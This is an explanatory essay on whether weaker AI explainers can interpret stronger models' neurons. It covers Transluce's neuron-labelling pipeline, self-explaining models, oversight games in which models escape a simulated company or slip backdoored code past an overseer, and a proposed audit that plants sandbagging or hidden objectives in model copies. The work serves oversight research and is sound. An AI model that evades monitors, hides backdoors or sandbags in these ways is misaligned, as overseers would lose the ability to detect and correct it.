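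### Many candidates and a good test

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to describe the neurons of another copy of itself. They did this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini read 10 to 20 of a neuron's top excerpts, with brackets around the most active tokens. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons.
2. A simulator scored the candidates on other excerpts, 20 that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones.
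3. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best candidates. The improved version then wrote the labels in Transluce's database.
4. The team fine-tuned Llama on the database's labels for 8,000 neurons.

Many of GPT-4o mini's candidate explanations were bad. One neuron in the last layer fires on word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". A candidate about "technical or context-specific words" scored 0.04, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The candidate that listed the fragments scored 0.86. GPT-4o mini needed to produce only one good candidate, because the simulator's scores could identify it.

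If each candidate independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k candidates is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each candidate explanation independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of 25 is correct is 93 percent for p = 0.1 and 22 percent for p = 0.01. A good test can therefore make up for an unreliable explainer by picking out the correct candidate. It can't help if the explainer is unable to recognise the pattern at all, because p is then zero however many attempts it makes.

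Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before answering lowered its scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that this made its candidate explanations less varied. On typical neurons, trying many different explanations seems to have helped more than reasoning more about each one.

The fine-tuned Llama scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging for small explainers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o mini, and Llama was trained on four times as many neurons, after an extra round of selection. The simulator was also a fine-tuned copy of Llama, which may have biased the scores towards descriptions written by another copy.

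The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini outscored the human expert on 75 of 100 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator and on 65 with an ordinary one. However, GPT-4o mini had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged three. The study didn't compare the Llama explainer with people or with a frontier model.

### Models that explain themselves

Those explainers read excerpts of text. In November 2025, a team at Transluce and MIT reported on explainers that read activations directly, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The team inserted a vector from the subject's residual stream into the explainer's input, in the place of a token, and trained the explainer to answer questions about it. There were three kinds of question:

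- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer describes which inputs activate a direction. The training answers were Neuronpedia's labels for sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B.
- **Activation patching.** The subject reads "Paris is the capital of", but some of its activations come from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the subject's answer changes, and to what. The correct answer is whatever the subject actually did.
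- **Input ablation.** The subject answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts what happens to the answer when the team removes the hint. Here too, running the subject gives the correct answer.

The feature labels are the least reliable of these sources. The team examined 100 descriptions that a judge model had scored 0, and attributed only 27 percent of those scores to the explainer. Most of the other zero scores came from faulty labels, inconsistent judging, or features that fire too rarely to predict.

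The table shows how well different explainers described Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The first column is the judge's rating of descriptions of new features. The other columns are simulation scores for kinds of vector that the explainers weren't trained on: whole activations, and differences between activations on two similar prompts.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
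|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

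The copy of the subject model did better than a model with nine times as many parameters. A difference in training method can't account for the gap. The team trained the larger model with a method that adjusts fewer parameters, but the copy did equally well when trained that way.

On features like those in training, being a different model from the subject lowered Qwen's score by only about six points. On whole activations, Qwen scored less than half as much as the subject's copy, and both Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than an untrained copy of the subject. Looking for something unexpected, as an auditor might, would be more like the test on whole activations.

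The earlier Llama did as well as the subject's copy, so an explainer apparently needs to be closely related to its subject but doesn't have to be a copy. This helps developers who want to use an older model that people have studied for years. But a close relative is also more likely to share the subject's flaws.

An explainer related to the subject model also needed less training data. With 1,024 training examples per layer, 0.8 percent of the total, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached only 35 percent of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

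In the patching test, Qwen predicted its own result exactly in 64.0 percent of cases, while Llama predicted Qwen's result exactly in 54.1 percent. Llama predicted its own result exactly in 48.6 percent of cases, compared with 41.7 percent when Qwen predicted it. Without the patched activation, Qwen and Llama still scored 59.9 and 45.2 percent on their own results, better than the other model did with it.

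Part of the advantage therefore probably comes from a model's ability to predict its own normal answer, which helps when half of the patches change nothing. A weak explainer could get the same information by running the subject and reading its answer.

In the hint test, however, Qwen predicted Llama's new answer exactly in 33.1 percent of cases, while Llama predicted its own in only 18.2 percent. Even after training, Llama was no better than chance at predicting its new answer. Capability can therefore matter more than privileged access when the explainer is bad at the task.

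The same test also comes closest to having a weaker model explain a stronger one. Llama predicted Qwen's answers exactly in 14.6 percent of cases, while Qwen predicted its own in 62.7 percent. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so they differ in ability at one task, not in size. None of the explainers in these comparisons was smaller than its subject, and the description test used autoencoder features, not neurons.

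The results suggest that general capability alone doesn't determine how well a model explains, but that a weak explainer from another model family would do badly at reading raw activations. Its disadvantage might be smaller if it worked from excerpts, as Transluce's earlier explainers did, and from experiments, because both give every explainer the same evidence.

### Capability still helps

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how well models of different sizes explain their own decisions. Each model had to edit a text so that its own prediction about the text would change. If the prediction changed, the edit counted as a faithful explanation.

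Faithfulness was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size, after the researchers controlled for the dataset, model family and prompt. If the trend holds from 8 to 64 billion parameters, which is three doublings, faithfulness would be 36 points higher. Larger models' edits also agreed better with the parts of the text that people considered decisive.

Every model explained only itself, so this doesn't show how well a small model would explain a large one. It does suggest that if models get better at explaining themselves as they grow, an explainer of fixed size could fall further behind a large model's own explanations.

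Some proposals therefore use an explainer that starts out at least as capable as the subject. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* discusses activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Among other improvements, it suggests starting from a model larger than the subject. Natural language autoencoders start from copies of the subject. Neither option is available to an auditor of the strongest model who distrusts it and every model as capable.

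The same post describes a problem with testing oracles of any size. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as whether a passage is positive, and hope they will also answer questions like "What is the model's goal?" Nobody knows the correct answer to the second kind, so a superficial but plausible answer is hard to catch, and a stronger explainer might give more plausible answers without being more accurate.

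Capability also matters for reading weights, which is harder than describing excerpts. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) discusses an experiment by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues with four small networks that play simplified computer games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from the raw weights what a network did. Willison then found that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could also interpret one of the examples.

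So a model far weaker than GPT-6 Astra could do some of the same work. But both models were much more capable than the networks they read, and reading a frontier model's weights this way would be a very different task.

### Whether different models have the same concepts

An outsider would be at less of a disadvantage if all models represented the world in much the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks are converging on shared representations, even when they learn from different data. The name refers to Plato's perfect Forms behind the imperfect things we see.

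Two models can be similar in this sense without having similar neurons. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, distinguish research on "rosetta neurons", which are neurons in different models that respond to the same pattern, from the hypothesis that the similarities between representations converge.

Suppose model A represents an input as the vector x, and model B represents it as

y = sRx

where R is a rotation and s is a positive number. For any two inputs, y₁ · y₂ = s²(x₁ · x₂), so the models agree completely about which inputs are alike. But say A represents animals as (1, 0) and vehicles as (0, 1), and R turns everything by 45 degrees. With s = 1, B represents animals as (0.71, 0.71) and vehicles as (−0.71, 0.71). A's first coordinate responds only to animals, while B's responds to both. Copying the labels from A to B would give wrong answers, even though the two models contain the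 same information.

A recent result comes closer to neurons. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, reports that Cheng and colleagues at Stanford could make neurons from one language model work in another after a simple rotation and scaling. The algebra above shows how this is possible. If a neuron in A has the input vector g, its version in B has the input vector Rg/s, and

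(Rg/s) · (sRx) = g · x

The transplanted neuron fires exactly when the original would have. If its output vector o becomes sRo, it also writes the equivalent vector to B's stream. Real models would match only approximately.

Trask expects this to lead to a public store of neurons, something like Wikipedia, and thinks it makes interpretability "probably solvable". The store could also hold labels. If it already contained 99.99 percent of a new model's neurons (an unmeasured figure from Trask), only about 3,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 30.6 million neurons would need new labels, few enough for an auditor to study very closely.

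The neurons without a match might be the hardest to explain, though, because they would include the neurons for whatever the new model had learned that earlier models hadn't. A matched neuron could also respond differently from its counterpart to some rare input. Two models might share nearly every ordinary concept while only one has a backdoor.

The Transluce and MIT experiment tested whether a different model explains the subject better when the two models' activations are aligned. Before training the 70-billion-parameter explainer, the team fitted a linear map from the subject's activations to the explainer's. On whole activations, this raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 57 percent of the gap with a copy of the subject used as the explainer. On activation differences, it closed 42 percent of the gap. Mismatched activations therefore account for part of a different model's disadvantage,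 but a large part remained after the linear mapping.

That map went from a small model to a larger one, but a weak explainer needs a map in the opposite direction. The residual stream has 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.1-70B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so any linear map from the larger to the smaller must discard at least half of the dimensions, though the discarded ones may carry little information.

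The forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, 29 November 2026) argues that the platonic representation hypothesis is right and that "weaker models can interpret larger models". It starts with Person Do Thing, a party game in which a player has to describe a secret word using only 33 permitted words. Players often do this easily for secret words like "chocolate", "salt" and "sun".

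The game illustrates how a small vocabulary can be enough when the listener already has the concept. Players can convey "chocolate" because everyone at the table knows what chocolate is. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would be much harder to convey, since the listener would have to learn the idea from the clues.

The argument from shared representations to weak explainers also depends on the weaker model having already learned the concepts in question. Converging models aren't yet identical, and a weak model may be further from the shared representations than a strong one. One person's forum post can't settle this, but its claim is easy to test by measuring how many of a large model's neurons a smaller model can describe when it has no matching neurons of its own.

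### Oversight games across a capability gap

More systematic evidence about capability gaps comes from games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play against each other and measured how the results changed with the players' ability.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

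p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then rated each model separately on how well it oversaw and how well it evaded oversight in each game. These ratings could rise faster or slower than the model's general rating, or stay flat.

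The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain of increasingly capable overseers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side of a debate is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
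| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a Python program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger. Even the result for Debate isn't very reassuring, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right about half the time.

A chain of intermediate models helps only a little, because each step is easier but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer is 500 points behind in general ability and 300 points behind at the game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point at the game for either side. In a single step, the overseer succeeds 15 percent of the time. With one intermediate model, each overseer is only 50 points behind at the game and succeeds 43 percent of the time, but both have to succeed, so the chain succeeds 18 percent of the time. With two intermediate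 models, that falls to 16 percent.

The games differed in who gained from extra ability. In Debate, on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained much more than the overseers because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer.

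That detail matters for audits because a planted flaw shouldn't be harder to find unless it is better hidden. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people. The players were models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o, acting out a role. An AI that talks its way out of a simulated company may be unable to escape a real one.

None of the games involved explaining neurons. An overseer in Mafia hears only what the other players choose to say, while an auditor with access to a model's weights can measure any activation and repeat any experiment. A neuron also doesn't adapt to the auditor's questions during the audit. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a weak explainer would fail, but they are a reason to measure success at several capability gaps before trusting a result from only one.

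### Testing a weak explainer on a planted danger

None of these experiments scores a weak explainer of a frontier model's neurons on whether it finds a planted dangerous behaviour. The hidden-objective audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 used this kind of score, but its natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model being audited. An experiment that combined this kind of score with a weak explainer could work as follows.

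One team makes 60 copies of a very capable model. It trains 30 to behave dangerously under some condition and gives the other 30 a similar amount of harmless training. The dangerous behaviors could include problems from Steinhardt's list for oversight models, such as sandbagging or having a hidden objective. The conditions should vary in difficulty, from a particular phrase to an invalid step in an advanced proof. A weak explainer that finds the phrase but misses the invalid step probably lacks the necessary concept.

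A separate team, which doesn't know which copies are dangerous, runs four explainers: a small and a large model from the subject's own family, and a small and a large model from another developer. Comparing sizes within each family shows the effect of capability, and comparing families at each size shows the effect of being related to the subject. All four should have the same budget, because a small model can then try many more candidates and run many more experiments, which may be its main advantage.

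The same reader model then receives each explainer's descriptions and must produce an input that triggers the danger, so any differences in the results come from the descriptions. The team should also run the reader with no descriptions and with descriptions shuffled among the neurons, because a capable reader might find some dangers just by talking to the model.

A finding counts only if the input makes the model misbehave, so no one has to judge whether a description is close enough. The 30 harmless copies show how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm.

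At Transluce's 2024 price, labeling every neuron in a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cost $1.4 million, so labeling 60 copies would cost about $84 million for each explainer. A cheaper first stage would label only the neurons known to carry the planted behaviour, mixed with random ones. If ablation showed that 200 neurons carried the behaviour, the team could add 20,000 random ones and pay about $930 per copy.

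This would show whether the explainer describes the relevant neurons correctly, but it would make the reader's job far too easy, because about one description in 100 would come from a relevant neuron, compared with one in 150,000 in the full model. The team would need at least a few full-scale runs to see whether the reader could still find the relevant descriptions.

Thirty dangerous copies would be enough to reveal large differences between explainers, but not to certify that any one of them is reliable. Even if all 30 dangers were found with an explainer's help, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 dangerous copies without a miss.

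Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones a model develops on its own. The team could reduce this problem by planting some behaviours during pretraining, when the model is still forming its concepts, and by withholding the original model so that the auditors can't look for neurons that changed. Pretraining a frontier model again would cost far more than all the labels, so this part of the experiment would probably have to use smaller subjects and even smaller explainers, with the same capability gap between them.
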